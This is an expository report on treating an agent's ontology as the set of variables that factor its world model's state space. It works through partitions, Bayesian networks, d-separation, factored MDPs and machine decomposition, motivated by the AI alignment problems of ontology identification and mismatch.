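# Ontology as the factorisation of a model's state space into variables

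## World models, states and variables

In the theory of intelligent agents, an agent's ontology is the set of distinctions it uses to represent its surroundings. A delivery robot's ontology might include its own position, who has asked for coffee and which doors are open. An agent's ontology matters because beliefs and goals have to be about something. If a robot's model contains nothing that stands for coffee, nobody can state "deliver the coffee" in that model's terms without first building the concept of coffee from what the model does contain. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, describes two problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Ontology identification means extracting the ontology from a neural network or another cognitive system. Ontology mismatch is the difficulty of translating human concepts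 and values into the network's ontology.

According to the post, an adequate formalism for ontologies is hard to find. One candidate starts with the set of states that the agent's model allows and treats the ontology as the variables into which the model factors that set. Bayesian networks apply this idea to a probability distribution, and factored Markov decision processes extend it to change, action and reward. Finite factored sets start with a set of states without given variables and derive the variables from ways of partitioning the set. All of these formalisms rely on a few definitions, which a switch and a lamp can illustrate.

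### States

A world model is the part of an agent, or a formal representation of that part, that specifies which states of the world are possible, how likely each one is and how states change. A state is one way the world could be, complete in every detail the model represents. The state space is the set of all states that the model distinguishes.

A model can treat different situations as the same state. In the fourth edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plan a drive across Romania with a model in which only the current city changes. The model omits the travelling companions, the weather and the radio programme, so two journeys that differ only in what the radio plays pass through the same states. Russell and Norvig say such an omission is safe if every detailed situation that counts as "in Arad" has some detailed route to one that counts as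 "in Sibiu", and the same holds for every other step of the plan.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* gives an example in which the condition can fail. A tutoring system might define its state as the set of topics a student knows. If the effect of a lesson also depends on the student's aptitude, the state must include aptitude too. Otherwise, the model will treat two students who know the same topics as identical, even if the same lesson affects them differently.

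The rest of this report uses a smaller example, a room with a switch that is up or down and a lamp that is on or off. The model leaves out everything else in the room, so its state space has four members: (up, on), (up, off), (down, on) and (down, off).

### Variables

A variable is a function that gives each state a value. The variable "switch" has the value *up* in two of the four states and *down* in the other two. Any variable sorts the states into groups that share a value. This sorting is called a partition because every state falls into exactly one group. Conversely, giving each group in a partition its own label defines a variable whose values are those labels. Replacing *up* and *down* with 1 and 0 doesn't change the partition, so mathematicians often treat the partition as the variable and the labels as arbitrary.

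The definition does not require a variable to correspond to a separate physical thing. "Agreement", which is *yes* when the lamp matches the switch position and *no* otherwise, is a function on the four states, just as "switch" and "lamp" are.

| State | Switch | Lamp | Agreement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (up, on) | up | on | yes | 0.54 |
| (up, off) | up | off | no | 0.06 |
| (down, on) | down | on | no | 0.04 |
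| (down, off) | down | off | yes | 0.36 |

Programmers usually do the opposite and choose the variables first. *Describing states* defines a state as a tuple of values, one for each state variable, and the state space as the Cartesian product S = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ, where Vᵢ is the set of possible values of the i-th variable. This set, called a product space, contains every combination of one value for each variable. With two positions for the switch and two for the lamp, the product has 2 × 2 = 4 members.

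If the states are given first, one has to check whether a set of variables yields a product space. A factorisation of a state space is a set of variables such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one state. Switch and lamp form a factorisation. So do switch and agreement: (up, yes) picks out (up, on), (up, no) picks out (up, off), (down, yes) picks out (down, off), and (down, no) picks out (down, on). Lamp and agreement also form one. The switch alone does not, because *up* matches two states. Nor do all three variables together, because they have eight combinations of values and there are only four states. For example, no state has the switch up, the lamp on and agreement *no*.

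In that last case one variable is superfluous. A variable is derived if the values of other variables determine its value. Planning research has long distinguished derived variables from primitive ones. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's book, explains that STRIPS, the planner that controlled the early robot Shakey, required its users to sort features into these two kinds. Rules about actions updated the primitive features, and logical clauses computed the derived ones from them. For the four states of the room, though, the sorting is a matter of choice. Agreement is derived if switch and lamp are taken as primitive, but switch and agreement could be the primitive variables instead, with the lamp derived from them.

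The obvious variables do not always factorise a larger state space. They do factorise Russell and Norvig's two-cell vacuum world, where the cleaner is in one of two cells and each cell is dirty or clean, because all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of values are states. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, the natural variables are the worker's position and, for each cell, whether it holds a box. These variables describe every state, but they are not a factorisation in the strict sense, because the number of boxes never changes and so their values do not combine freely. An eight-by-eight grid with a dozen boxes has just over 200 trillion states, but there are far more combinations of values, most of them with the wrong number of boxes.

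### Atomic, factored and structured representations

An agent can do without variables. Russell and Norvig, in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three kinds of representation by how much of a state's internal structure they show. An atomic representation shows none. A factored representation describes a state as a set of attributes with values, and a structured representation describes the world as objects and the relations between them. Their example of route-finding in Romania is atomic, because each state is just a name, such as "Arad", and the search algorithm needs only the list of names reachable from it.

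The usual argument for moving beyond atomic states is that there are too many to specify individually. *Agent Design Space*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's book, points out that thirty true-or-false propositions encode 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states, and that thirty propositions are easier to specify and reason with than a billion separate states. Poole and Mackworth's example of handwritten digits is more extreme. An image of 28 by 28 black or white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible states, so nobody could write a rule that assigns a digit to each one separately. Recognition systems instead define the rule over features such as line segments, and modern systems learn the features. Poole and Mackworth add that a compact representation is a sign of understanding, since an agent can have one only if it has captured some regularity in its domain.

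Structured representations extend factored ones by letting one rule cover many variables. In factored form, a house with several switches needs a separate feature for the position of each switch. With a relation *position(switch, value)*, the agent can hold general knowledge about switches and apply it to one it has never encountered. Poole and Mackworth also consider 1,000 students and 100 courses. The single relation *passed* then represents 100,000 propositions, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, and one definition of how passing depends on the grade covers all of these propositions.

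If the set of objects is fixed and finite, a structured representation can be converted into a factored one, with a feature for each possible relationship among the objects. An account of ontology in terms of variables can therefore cover much of what we say about objects. It does not cover cases where the number of objects is unbounded. In those cases, as Poole and Mackworth note, an agent has to reason with relations instead of a list of features.

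### Probability and the two meanings of "factorisation"

Partitions and products don't involve probabilities, but a joint distribution assigns one to every state. When the variables factorise the state space, this is the same as assigning a probability to every combination of their values. In the example, the switch is up 60% of the time, and the lamp agrees with it 90% of the time whichever way the switch is set. The state (up, on) therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, (up, off) has 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, (down, on) has 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and (down, off) has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The four probabilities sum to 1. The probability that the lamp is on is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

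Two variables X and Y are independent if P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y) for every pair of values. Learning the value of one then does not change the probabilities of the other. The state (up, on) is convenient for testing all three pairs because it has probability 0.54 under each description.

| Pair of variables | Values in the state (up, on) | Joint probability | Product of the separate probabilities |
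|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, lamp | up, on | 0.54 | 0.60 × 0.58 = 0.348 |
| Switch, agreement | up, yes | 0.54 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 |
| Lamp, agreement | on, yes | 0.54 | 0.58 × 0.90 = 0.522 |

Switch and lamp are strongly dependent, and lamp and agreement are slightly dependent. Switch and agreement are independent, because the product of their probabilities equals the joint probability in all four states. The remaining three products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for (up, no), 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for (down, yes) and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for (down, no). The same four states with the same probabilities can therefore be described by two independent variables or by two strongly dependent ones.

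Conditional independence is the same test with a third variable held fixed. X and Y are independent given Z if P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) × P(y | z) for every value z that has positive probability, where the bar means "given that". Suppose the switch also controls a second lamp, which agrees with it 90% of the time and fails separately from the first. The two lamps are dependent, because both are on with probability 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49, well above 0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34. When the switch is up, both are on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and when it is down, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each is the product of the lamps' separate probabilities, so once the switch's position is known, the state of one lamp gives no further information about the other.

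Fixing a variable can also make independent variables dependent. In the original room, the switch and agreement are independent when the lamp's state is not fixed. If the lamp is on, the switch is up exactly when there is agreement, so either one determines the other.

"Factorisation" therefore has two meanings. Factorising a distribution means writing a joint distribution as a product of smaller terms, over variables already chosen. For switch and lamp the product is P(switch) × P(lamp | switch), and for switch and agreement it is the simpler P(switch) × P(agreement). Factorising a state space means choosing the variables, which does not involve probabilities. If all four states had probability 0.25, the two variables in each of the three pairs would be independent, but each pair would still divide the state space in the same way.

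### Ontology as factoring, and its rivals

The thesis that ontology concerns factorisation comes from a comment under *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment*, which describes ontology as "mostly about how an agent factors its models/cognition". This usage is narrower than the philosophical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* explains that a philosophical ontology aims to identify the fundamental constituents of reality, whereas computer scientists ask what to assume exists in some domain for some computational purpose. The factoring thesis uses the word in the computer scientists' sense, since a model can factor its states into the variables "switch" and "agreement" whether or not "agreement" names anything fundamental.

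The commenter was responding to the post's definition of an ontology as the system of functions, relations and objects in a mind's internal formal language. The post formalises this by splitting a cognitive system F into two stages, F = R ∘ O. The ontology O translates sensory input into the internal language, and a reasoner R uses the result to select an action. R must be equivalent to some process of symbolic reasoning, such as inference in a Bayesian network, while O has no formal constraints. The loose reading requires only that F has the same inputs and outputs as some such pair. The strict reading also requires that, if F runs as a sequence of elementary arithmetic steps, O ends and R begins at some point in that sequence. According to the post, trained networks probably don't meet either standard.

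The commenter liked this as a toy set-up but usually pictures something else, and offered two alternatives. One concerns a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised learner whose hypotheses about the world are computer programs. For a given hypothesis, the inductor's ontology is the variables and functions that the program defines. The commenter credits this idea to some combination of Abram Demski and Steve Petersen. In the room example, two programs can make identical predictions but have different ontologies. The first program draws the switch position and then sets the lamp to match it nine times out of ten. The second draws the switch position, separately draws whether the lamp agrees with the switch, and computes the lamp's state from the two. Both produce the four probabilities above, but only the second has a variable for agreement.

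The other alternative starts from a Bayesian learner that builds a generative model, which is a model of how its sense data arise. The model contains latent variables, which the learner does not observe and has to infer. For an observer who sees only the lamp, the switch might be such a variable. The ontology consists of the latent variables and their relationships to the sense data and to one another. This definition emphasises what lies behind the data, whereas the account in terms of variables includes both observed and unobserved ones.

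The commenter objected that neither alternative makes the role of factoring obvious enough. A more extreme example than the room makes that role clearer. In a model that tracked every particle in the house, each state would determine whether the lamp is on, so "lamp" would be a function on the model's states, but the model need never compute that function. Even four states can be partitioned in fifteen ways. If every partition counted, any two models with the same state space would have the same ontology, and the term could not distinguish them. The thesis restricts ontology to the variables that the model actually uses. It is still a single sentence in a forum thread, proposing how to use a term, and "models/cognition" conflates how a model is written down with which quantities an agent uses when it thinks, which could differ.

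LessWrong's *Ontology* page instead describes an ontology as a collection of sets of possible objects. For example, Alice's ontology includes the set of things she would consider chairs, and Bob's includes a very similar set. This overlap lets them understand each other easily, provided that neither has a vast number of other sets that also overlap with the chair set. A set of chairs contains objects rather than states, so it fits most naturally in a structured representation. Given a fixed list of objects, it translates into one true-or-false variable per object.

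Ben Ihrig's *Clarifying Alignment Fundamentals Through the Lens of Ontology* (2024) treats concepts as functions that output a value. A central example is a neural network, in which every neuron is a concept, whether or not a human could make sense of it. These concepts are variables in the sense above, but they need not be few, and their values need not combine freely.

Another comment under the post gives the most permissive definition, that ontology is simply telling one thing apart from another. By this definition, a sensor that sets the voltage on a wire high or low, depending on whether the light reaching it exceeds a threshold, already has an ontology. The commenter suggests that people may be less confused about what an ontology is than about how complex an ontology they can claim a given system has. The sensor's state space consists of one variable with two values, bright and dark,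 so it cannot be factored further.

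## Bayesian networks: factoring a probability distribution

A Bayesian network writes a joint distribution as a product of small tables, one for each variable, and pairs the product with a graph that shows which variables each table depends on. Someone has to choose the variables before the distribution can be factorised. *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Koller and Friedman, 2009) traces the framework to papers by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his colleagues, which led up to Pearl's 1988 textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Earlier diagnostic programs had already used probabilities, but they assumed that a patient's symptoms are independent of one another given the disease. One such program diagnosed acute abdominal pain correctly in over 90% of cases, while expert physicians averaged about 65%. AI researchers still turned away from probability, partly because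 they believed it always required such strong independence assumptions. In a Bayesian network, the designer chooses which independencies to assume for each variable.

### From the chain rule to a graph

*The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of Koller and Friedman's book, uses a model of a student with five variables: the difficulty of a course (easy or hard), the student's intelligence (low or high), the grade (A, B or C), the score on the SAT university entrance test (low or high), and the professor's letter of recommendation (weak or strong). The professor can't remember her students, so she bases the letter on the grade alone. Every combination of values is possible, so the model has 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 states.

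To build the network, one first puts the variables in some order, here difficulty (D), intelligence (I), grade (G), SAT score (S) and letter (L). The chain rule of probability then gives

P(D, I, G, S, L) = P(D) × P(I | D) × P(G | D, I) × P(S | D, I, G) × P(L | D, I, G, S).

This equation holds for any distribution and any order of the variables, but each term still depends on all the variables before it. Dropping the ones that make no difference simplifies the equation. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) gives the procedure, which finds, for each variable, a minimal set of predecessors that makes it independent of all its other predecessors. These are the variable's parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the variable.

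In the student model, intelligence doesn't depend on how hard the course is, so it has no parents. The grade depends on both. Given intelligence, the SAT score depends on neither the course nor the grade, and given the grade, the letter depends on nothing else. The product shrinks to

P(D, I, G, S, L) = P(D) × P(I) × P(G | D, I) × P(S | I) × P(L | G).

The general form is P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), with one term for each variable. Arrows always run from earlier variables to later ones, so the graph has no cycles and is called a directed acyclic graph. Pearl and colleagues show that any other order compatible with the arrows produces the same graph, so the original order no longer matters once the network is complete.

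The chapter fills in the tables as follows.

| Variable | Values of its parents | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | none | hard 0.4 |
| Intelligence | none | high 0.3 |
| Grade | low intelligence, easy course | A 0.30, B 0.40, C 0.30 |
| Grade | low intelligence, hard course | A 0.05, B 0.25, C 0.70 |
| Grade | high intelligence, easy course | A 0.90, B 0.08, C 0.02 |
| Grade | high intelligence, hard course | A 0.50, B 0.30, C 0.20 |
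| SAT score | low intelligence; high intelligence | high 0.05; high 0.80 |
| Letter | grade A; B; C | strong 0.90; 0.60; 0.01 |

The probability of any state is a product of five entries. For a highly intelligent student who gets a B in an easy course, a high SAT score and a weak letter, it is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.004608.

### Counting the numbers

A plain table of probabilities for the 48 states requires 47 numbers, since the last probability follows from the rest. The network requires 15: one each for difficulty and intelligence, eight for the grade, two for the SAT score and three for the letter.

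The gap widens quickly with more variables. For 20 binary variables, a full table takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 numbers. In a network, each variable needs one number for each combination of its parents' values, so a variable with three parents needs 2³ = 8. If no variable has more than three parents, the whole network takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + (17 × 8) = 143 numbers. The first three terms are smaller because the first three variables in the order have only 0, 1 and 2 predecessors that could be parents.

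Besides saving storage, a Bayesian network is easier to specify and extend than a full joint table. *The Bayesian Network Representation* points out that no expert can supply a million tiny probabilities, and that estimating them would take an impractical amount of data. Adding the grade to a model of intelligence and SAT scores changes every entry of the joint table, but the network keeps its two existing tables and gains one more.

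These savings depend on assumptions. If each of the 20 variables kept all its predecessors as parents, the network would need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ numbers, which is 1,048,575 again. Every missing arrow rules out some distributions, and the model gives wrong answers if the true distribution is among them. The early diagnostic programs had this problem. High blood pressure and obesity are both signs of heart disease but are also correlated with each other, so a program that treats them as independent given the disease counts some of the evidence twice. Some studies found that such programs diagnosed less accurately as they took in more features.

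### The effect of a poor order

The chain rule works for any order of the variables, but some orders leave far more arrows in the network. A standard teaching example has a house alarm that a burglary or an earthquake can set off, and two neighbours who may call when they hear it. If causes come before effects in the order, burglary and earthquake need one number each, the alarm needs four and each neighbour's call needs two. The total is ten, compared with 31 for a full table (lecture slides by Weld and Fox).

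University of Waterloo's *Constructing a Bayesian Network* adds the same variables in nearly the opposite order, starting with the calls of the two neighbours, Watson and Gibbon. One call makes the other more likely, so Gibbon's call needs Watson's as a parent. The alarm depends on both calls. Burglary depends only on the alarm, but earthquake depends on both the alarm and burglary, because when the alarm is ringing, a burglary makes an earthquake less likely. This network needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 13 probabilities. With the order Watson, Gibbon, earthquake, burglary, alarm, no arrow can be removed, and the count is back at 31.

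All these networks can represent the same distribution. The denser ones have extra arrows that hide independencies, and they require probabilities that are hard to judge, such as the probability of an earthquake given a burglary and an alarm, an example from Oregon State University course slides. Putting causes first usually helps, although the definition of a Bayesian network doesn't require arrows to point from causes to effects.

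### Reading independence from the graph

The construction uses one independence statement for each variable, but these statements imply many others. A rule called d-separation (the *d* stands for "directed") can be used to check for these from the graph alone, for example to see whether a student's SAT score provides any information about how hard the course was. The rule is based on the three ways a path can pass through a variable.

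In the chain intelligence → grade → letter, a weak letter lowers the probability of high intelligence from 30% to 14%. A recruiter who already knows that the grade was a C puts that probability at 7.9%, and the weak letter doesn't change it, because the letter depends on intelligence only through the grade. Knowing the middle variable of any chain blocks the path between its ends in this way.

Like the switch with two lamps, SAT score ← intelligence → grade is a fork, in which two variables share a parent. By the chapter's tables, learning that a student has a high SAT score raises the probability of an A from 36% to 67%. If we already know that the student's intelligence is high, the probability is 74% whether or not we know the score. As in the chain, fixing the middle variable blocks the path.

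In a collider, two arrows meet, as in difficulty → grade ← intelligence, and the rule reverses. If the recruiter doesn't know the grade, learning that the course was hard leaves the probability of high intelligence at 30%. If the recruiter knows the student got a B, that probability is 17.5%, and learning that the course was hard raises it to 34%, because the difficulty partly explains the B. Information about a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013, originally from 1988) gives the example of rain and a broken pipe, either of which can make a pavement wet. The two causes are independent until someone learns that the pavement is wet, or that a passer-by broke a leg on it.

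These patterns lead to the full definition. A path is a route along the arrows in either direction. A set of variables Z blocks a path if

- the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. The 1989 paper *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) credits the definition to Pearl's 1988 book and gives an algorithm for testing d-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows.

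The only path between the SAT score and the course's difficulty is SAT score ← intelligence → grade ← difficulty. If nothing else is observed, the collider at the grade blocks this path, and the probability of a hard course stays at 40% whatever the score. Observing a C opens the path. The C alone raises the probability of a hard course to 62.9%, and a high SAT score raises it further, to about 76%, because low intelligence is then a less plausible explanation for the C.

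### What the graph guarantees

d-separation is sound: if Z d-separates X from Y, they are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises along the graph. It is also complete, in that if Z does not d-separate them, at least one such distribution makes them dependent given Z. No rule that looks only at the graph could therefore find more independencies. Geiger and Pearl proved completeness by constructing a suitable distribution for each case. They then described an operation that merges distributions so that an independence holds in the result only if it holds in all the ingredients. With it they showed that every graph has a single distribution with exactly the independencies that d-separation identifies. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) arrives at the same criterion without probabilities, by asking whether changing one variable can alter another when functions at the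 nodes compute the values.

These results describe what follows from a graph. Whether a graph suits a particular distribution depends on two conditions.

The Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. *Graphical Models in a Nutshell* (Koller, Friedman and colleagues) gives the theorems showing that a distribution satisfies this condition exactly when it factorises along the graph. Every d-separation in the graph then corresponds to an independence in the distribution, a property called soundness. Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the distribution appears in the graph as a d-separation. A graph that meets both conditions is a perfect map of the distribution.

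Faithfulness can fail by numerical coincidence. Suppose that 80% of students study hard for a difficult course and 20% for an easy one. In the easy course, the probability of an A is 0.9 with hard study and 0.4 without it. In the difficult course, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. The overall probability of an A is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 in the easy course and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5 in the difficult one. Difficulty and grade are therefore independent, even though they are connected by an arrow and by a second path through study. Koller and colleagues regard such independencies as flukes of the chosen numbers, and almost any small change to the numbers removes them.

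Some distributions have no perfect map for a reason that is harder to avoid. Koller and colleagues model tuberculosis among four patients, where patients 1 and 4 have each been in contact with patients 2 and 3, but not with each other. Patients 1 and 4 are independent given the other two, and so are patients 2 and 3. If the four links are drawn as arrows without forming a cycle, two arrows must point to the same patient. If that is patient 2, fixing patients 2 and 3 opens a path between 1 and 4, so d-separation does not imply their independence. An undirected graph, called a Markov network, can represent both independences.

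A single directed graph can't always show every independence between variables, but according to a theorem in *Causal Networks* (2013), if a graph is built from each possible order of the variables, every independence appears in at least one of the graphs. For 20 variables, though, there are about 2.4 quintillion orders. Derived variables are another obstacle. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show in *Factored Space Models* that a distribution that includes them generally has no perfect map.

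### Independence in one context only

The arrows in a Bayesian network don't show when one variable depends on another only for some values of a third. Suppose a lamp's state depends on whether it is plugged in, whether the switch is up and whether the bulb works. If the lamp is unplugged, neither the switch nor the bulb matters. The graph still needs all three arrows, because the switch and the bulb matter when the lamp is plugged in.

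*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1996) defines this idea precisely. X and Y are independent given Z in the context C = c if P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c) whenever P(Z, c, Y) > 0. Ordinary conditional independence given C and Z requires this equality for every value of C. In the paper's example, as with the lamp, one value of one parent makes the other two irrelevant. A full table for the lamp's three binary parents has eight numbers, but five are enough, one for when the lamp is unplugged and four for when it is plugged in.

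Boutilier and colleagues find what follows from such a context by deleting the arrows that have no effect in it and applying d-separation to the remaining graph. They prove that this test is sound and as complete as any test based on the same information could be. They store the smaller table as a tree. For the lamp, the tree branches first on whether it is plugged in, and then on the switch and the bulb only if it is. The tree's five endpoints divide the eight combinations of parent values into five groups. These groups form a partition, and therefore a variable, which affects how the model computes the lamp's state but has no node in the graph.

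### When inference stays expensive

Inference means computing the probability of some variables given observed values of others. This can take a lot of computation even when the network is compact. Koller and colleagues report that even deciding whether a value has a probability above zero is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in every case. They also report that approximating the right answer to within any margin below one half is NP-hard.

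The shape of the graph often makes it easier to compute probabilities. In a chain of 20 binary variables, for example, finding the probability that the last one is true by summing over the joint distribution means going through 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of the other variables. It is much quicker to compute the second variable's probabilities from the first's, then the third's from the second's, and so on along the chain. This takes 19 steps, each with a table of four entries.

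Treewidth measures how far a graph is from allowing this kind of shortcut. The first step in finding it is to ignore the direction of the arrows and link any two parents that share a child. The next is to add links until every loop of four or more variables has a link between two variables that are not neighbours on the loop. These links are chosen to make the largest group of variables that are all linked to one another as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one. Exact methods that work on such groups need a table over each one, so with binary variables and treewidth *w* the largest table has 2^(*w*+1) entries.

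A chain has treewidth 1, and an *n*-by-*n* grid has treewidth *n* (Koller and colleagues give 4 for a four-by-four grid). In a 50-by-50 grid of binary variables where each variable's parents are its neighbours above and to the left, each variable needs at most four numbers, so the whole network takes fewer than 10,000. But the largest table for exact inference has at least 2⁵¹ entries, more than two quadrillion.

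Exact inference is efficient when treewidth is low, but it can also be efficient in a network with high treewidth if the tables contain regularities that the graph doesn't show. Boutilier and colleagues use one such regularity, context-specific independence, to break up large groups of variables. d-separation can also reduce the work by identifying tables that don't affect the answer. For example, one can calculate the probability of an A in the student model without the tables for the SAT score and the letter.

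### The list of variables

All these methods start from a given list of variables. Koller and Friedman call the choice of variables and their values "an important design decision" that depends on the questions the model should answer. They write that a human usually specifies the attributes even when an algorithm learns the network from data.

In the room with the switch and lamp, a network over those two variables has an arrow and needs three numbers. Switch and agreement are independent, so a network over them has no arrow and needs only two. Reordering switch and lamp never produces the second network, because the construction can drop arrows but can't replace variables. Needing fewer numbers doesn't make the second network better for every purpose. Whether the lamp is on is a variable in the first network, but has to be worked out from both variables in the second.

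Garrabrant and colleagues note that causal graphs, which are the same kind of graph as those in Bayesian networks, work best when the relevant variables are already known. Often they aren't. For example, if the given variables are the pixels of an image, an object's position is a function of many pixels. A network over the pixels could match the distribution of images exactly without having a node for any object.

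## Factored Markov decision processes: factoring change, action and reward

A Bayesian network over the switch and the lamp describes the room at a single moment. An agent acting in the room also needs to know how each action changes it and which results are worth having. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds this information to a set of states. A factored MDP breaks up the change and the reward by variable, much as a Bayesian network breaks up a distribution.

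### States, actions and rewards

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, a paper first published in 2003, define an MDP by four components:

- a finite set of states
- a finite set of actions
- a transition model P(x′ | x, a), which gives the probability that action a in state x leads to state x′
- a reward function R(x, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state x.

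A policy assigns an action to every state. Its value in a state is the expected sum of all future rewards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its size. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and its value function V* satisfies the Bellman equation

V*(x) = maxₐ [R(x, a) + γ × Σ P(x′ | x, a) × V*(x′)],

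where the sum runs over all next states x′. The best action is the one with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted value of the states it may lead to.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state. In the survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011, first published in 1999) point out that this is a property of the model, not the system itself. If the next state depends on the last few states, a modeller can restore the assumption by including them in a larger state. For example, if the lamp in the four-state room responds to the switch one step late, the assumption fails, and adding the switch's previous position as a variable restores it.

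### One network for each action

In a factored MDP, each action has a Bayesian network with two slices, one for the state variables now and one for the same variables at the next step. Arrows run from the first slice to the second, so each variable's next value depends on a few parents among the current values:

P(x′ | x, a) = ∏ Pₐ(x′ᵢ | parents of X′ᵢ).

The reward is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a small set of variables. This set is the term's scope.

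Boutilier, Dean and Hanks give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. Its state has six variables: the robot's location (five values), the tidiness of the lab (five values), and four true-or-false variables for whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has mail, whether someone has asked for coffee and whether the robot has coffee. There are therefore 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. The action "deliver coffee" works only if the robot is in the office and has coffee. The robot then no longer has the coffee, and the request is fulfilled. In this action's network, the parents of "has coffee" are itself and the location, and the parents of "coffee requested" are itself, "has coffee" and the location. If nothing else happens in the meantime, each of the other four variables has only itself as a parent. The network takes 74 numbers to describe this action,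 compared with 400 × 399 = 159,600 for a full transition table.

With 20 binary variables, a full table for one action has 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ entries, about 1.1 trillion. If each variable's next value has three parents, the network needs 20 × 2³ = 160 numbers.

The robot's reward could be the sum of three terms, one for an unfulfilled coffee request, one for waiting mail and one for the lab's tidiness. This sum is compact, but it can't represent every reward function. If tidiness mattered only when there was no coffee request, one term would have to depend on both variables.

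### Variables that change separately

In the room, "agreement" can represent the condition of the wiring. The lamp matches the switch when the wiring is sound and does the opposite when it is faulty. Suppose the wiring stays in the same condition from one step to the next, and the agent takes the action "set the switch up". In (down, off) the wiring is sound, so the action leads to (up, on). In (down, on) the wiring is faulty, so the action leads to (up, off). If the switch is already up, nothing changes. This action has a different network for each pair of variables.

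| Variables | Next value of the first | Next value of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, agreement | up, whatever the state | same as agreement now |
| Switch, lamp | up, whatever the state | on if switch and lamp match now, otherwise off |
| Lamp, agreement | on if agreement is *yes* now, otherwise off | same as agreement now |

When the state is factored into switch and agreement, each variable's next value depends at most on its own current value, but with switch and lamp, the lamp's next value has both variables as parents. This difference comes from the dynamics, so it would remain even if all four states were equally likely and their distribution favoured no pair of variables.

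Chance makes the entanglement worse. Suppose the switch sticks 10% of the time, so that from (down, off) the next state is (up, on) with probability 0.9 and (down, off) with probability 0.1. The switch's next position and the lamp's next state are now correlated even given the current state. Multiplying their separate probabilities would give (up, off) a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, although that state is impossible if the wiring is sound. The network therefore needs an arrow from the switch's next position to the lamp's next state, which it wouldn't need if the variables were switch and agreement. Guestrin and colleagues leave such arrows out of their basic definition but can handle them with a small modification.

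Switch and agreement are less convenient for the reward, though. If the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on, the reward depends only on the lamp variable when the state is factored into switch and lamp, but on both variables when it is factored into switch and agreement.

The best variables also depend on the available actions. Suppose an electrician can rewire the lamp so that it goes off and the switch stays where it is. With switch and lamp as the variables, each one's next value again depends at most on its own current value, because the lamp goes off whatever the state. Agreement after the rewiring depends on the switch, since an unlit lamp agrees only with a switch that is down. Switch and agreement therefore suit "set the switch up" but not "rewire".

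### Splitting a machine into parts

The question of which variables change separately is older than factored MDPs. Hartmanis and Stearns (1966), in *Algebraic Structure Theory of Sequential Machines*, study it in machines with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Such a machine is like an MDP without chance or reward, with inputs as actions.

Their theory works with partitions of the machine's states. A partition has the substitution property if, for each input, all the states in a group move to the same group. If we treat the current state's group as a variable, its next value then depends only on its current value and the input, so a smaller machine can track it without the rest of the state. If several partitions have this property, and no two states share a group in all of them, smaller machines running in parallel can reproduce the original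 one.

If the room's only inputs are "set the switch up" and "set the switch down", switch and agreement both have the substitution property, and together they identify every state. The room therefore splits into a machine for the switch's position and another for the wiring. Lamp lacks the property, because (up, on) and (down, on) both have the lamp on but lead to different lamp states after "set the switch up". If "rewire" is added as a third input, agreement loses the property too. Switch is then the only one of the fifteen partitions of the four states that has it, apart from the two trivial ones that put all states in one group or each in its own, so the machine no longer splits into separate parts.

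Some machines cannot be split into parts that run independently. A counter that cycles through six states splits into a two-state counter and a three-state counter, because the remainders after division by 2 and by 3 each advance on their own and together identify the state. A four-state counter cannot be split this way, because its only non-trivial partition that advances on its own is odd against even. In binary, the last digit changes independently of the first, but whether the first digit changes depends on the last.

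The theory also covers that case. It describes all loop-free arrangements, in which a part may depend on earlier parts but not on later ones. It also uses partition pairs, in which the input and a state's group in one partition determine the next state's group in another. A partition pair is the deterministic version of an arrow between the two slices of a factored MDP. In the room, agreement and lamp form such a pair for the two switch inputs, since the condition of the wiring and the new switch position determine what the lamp does.

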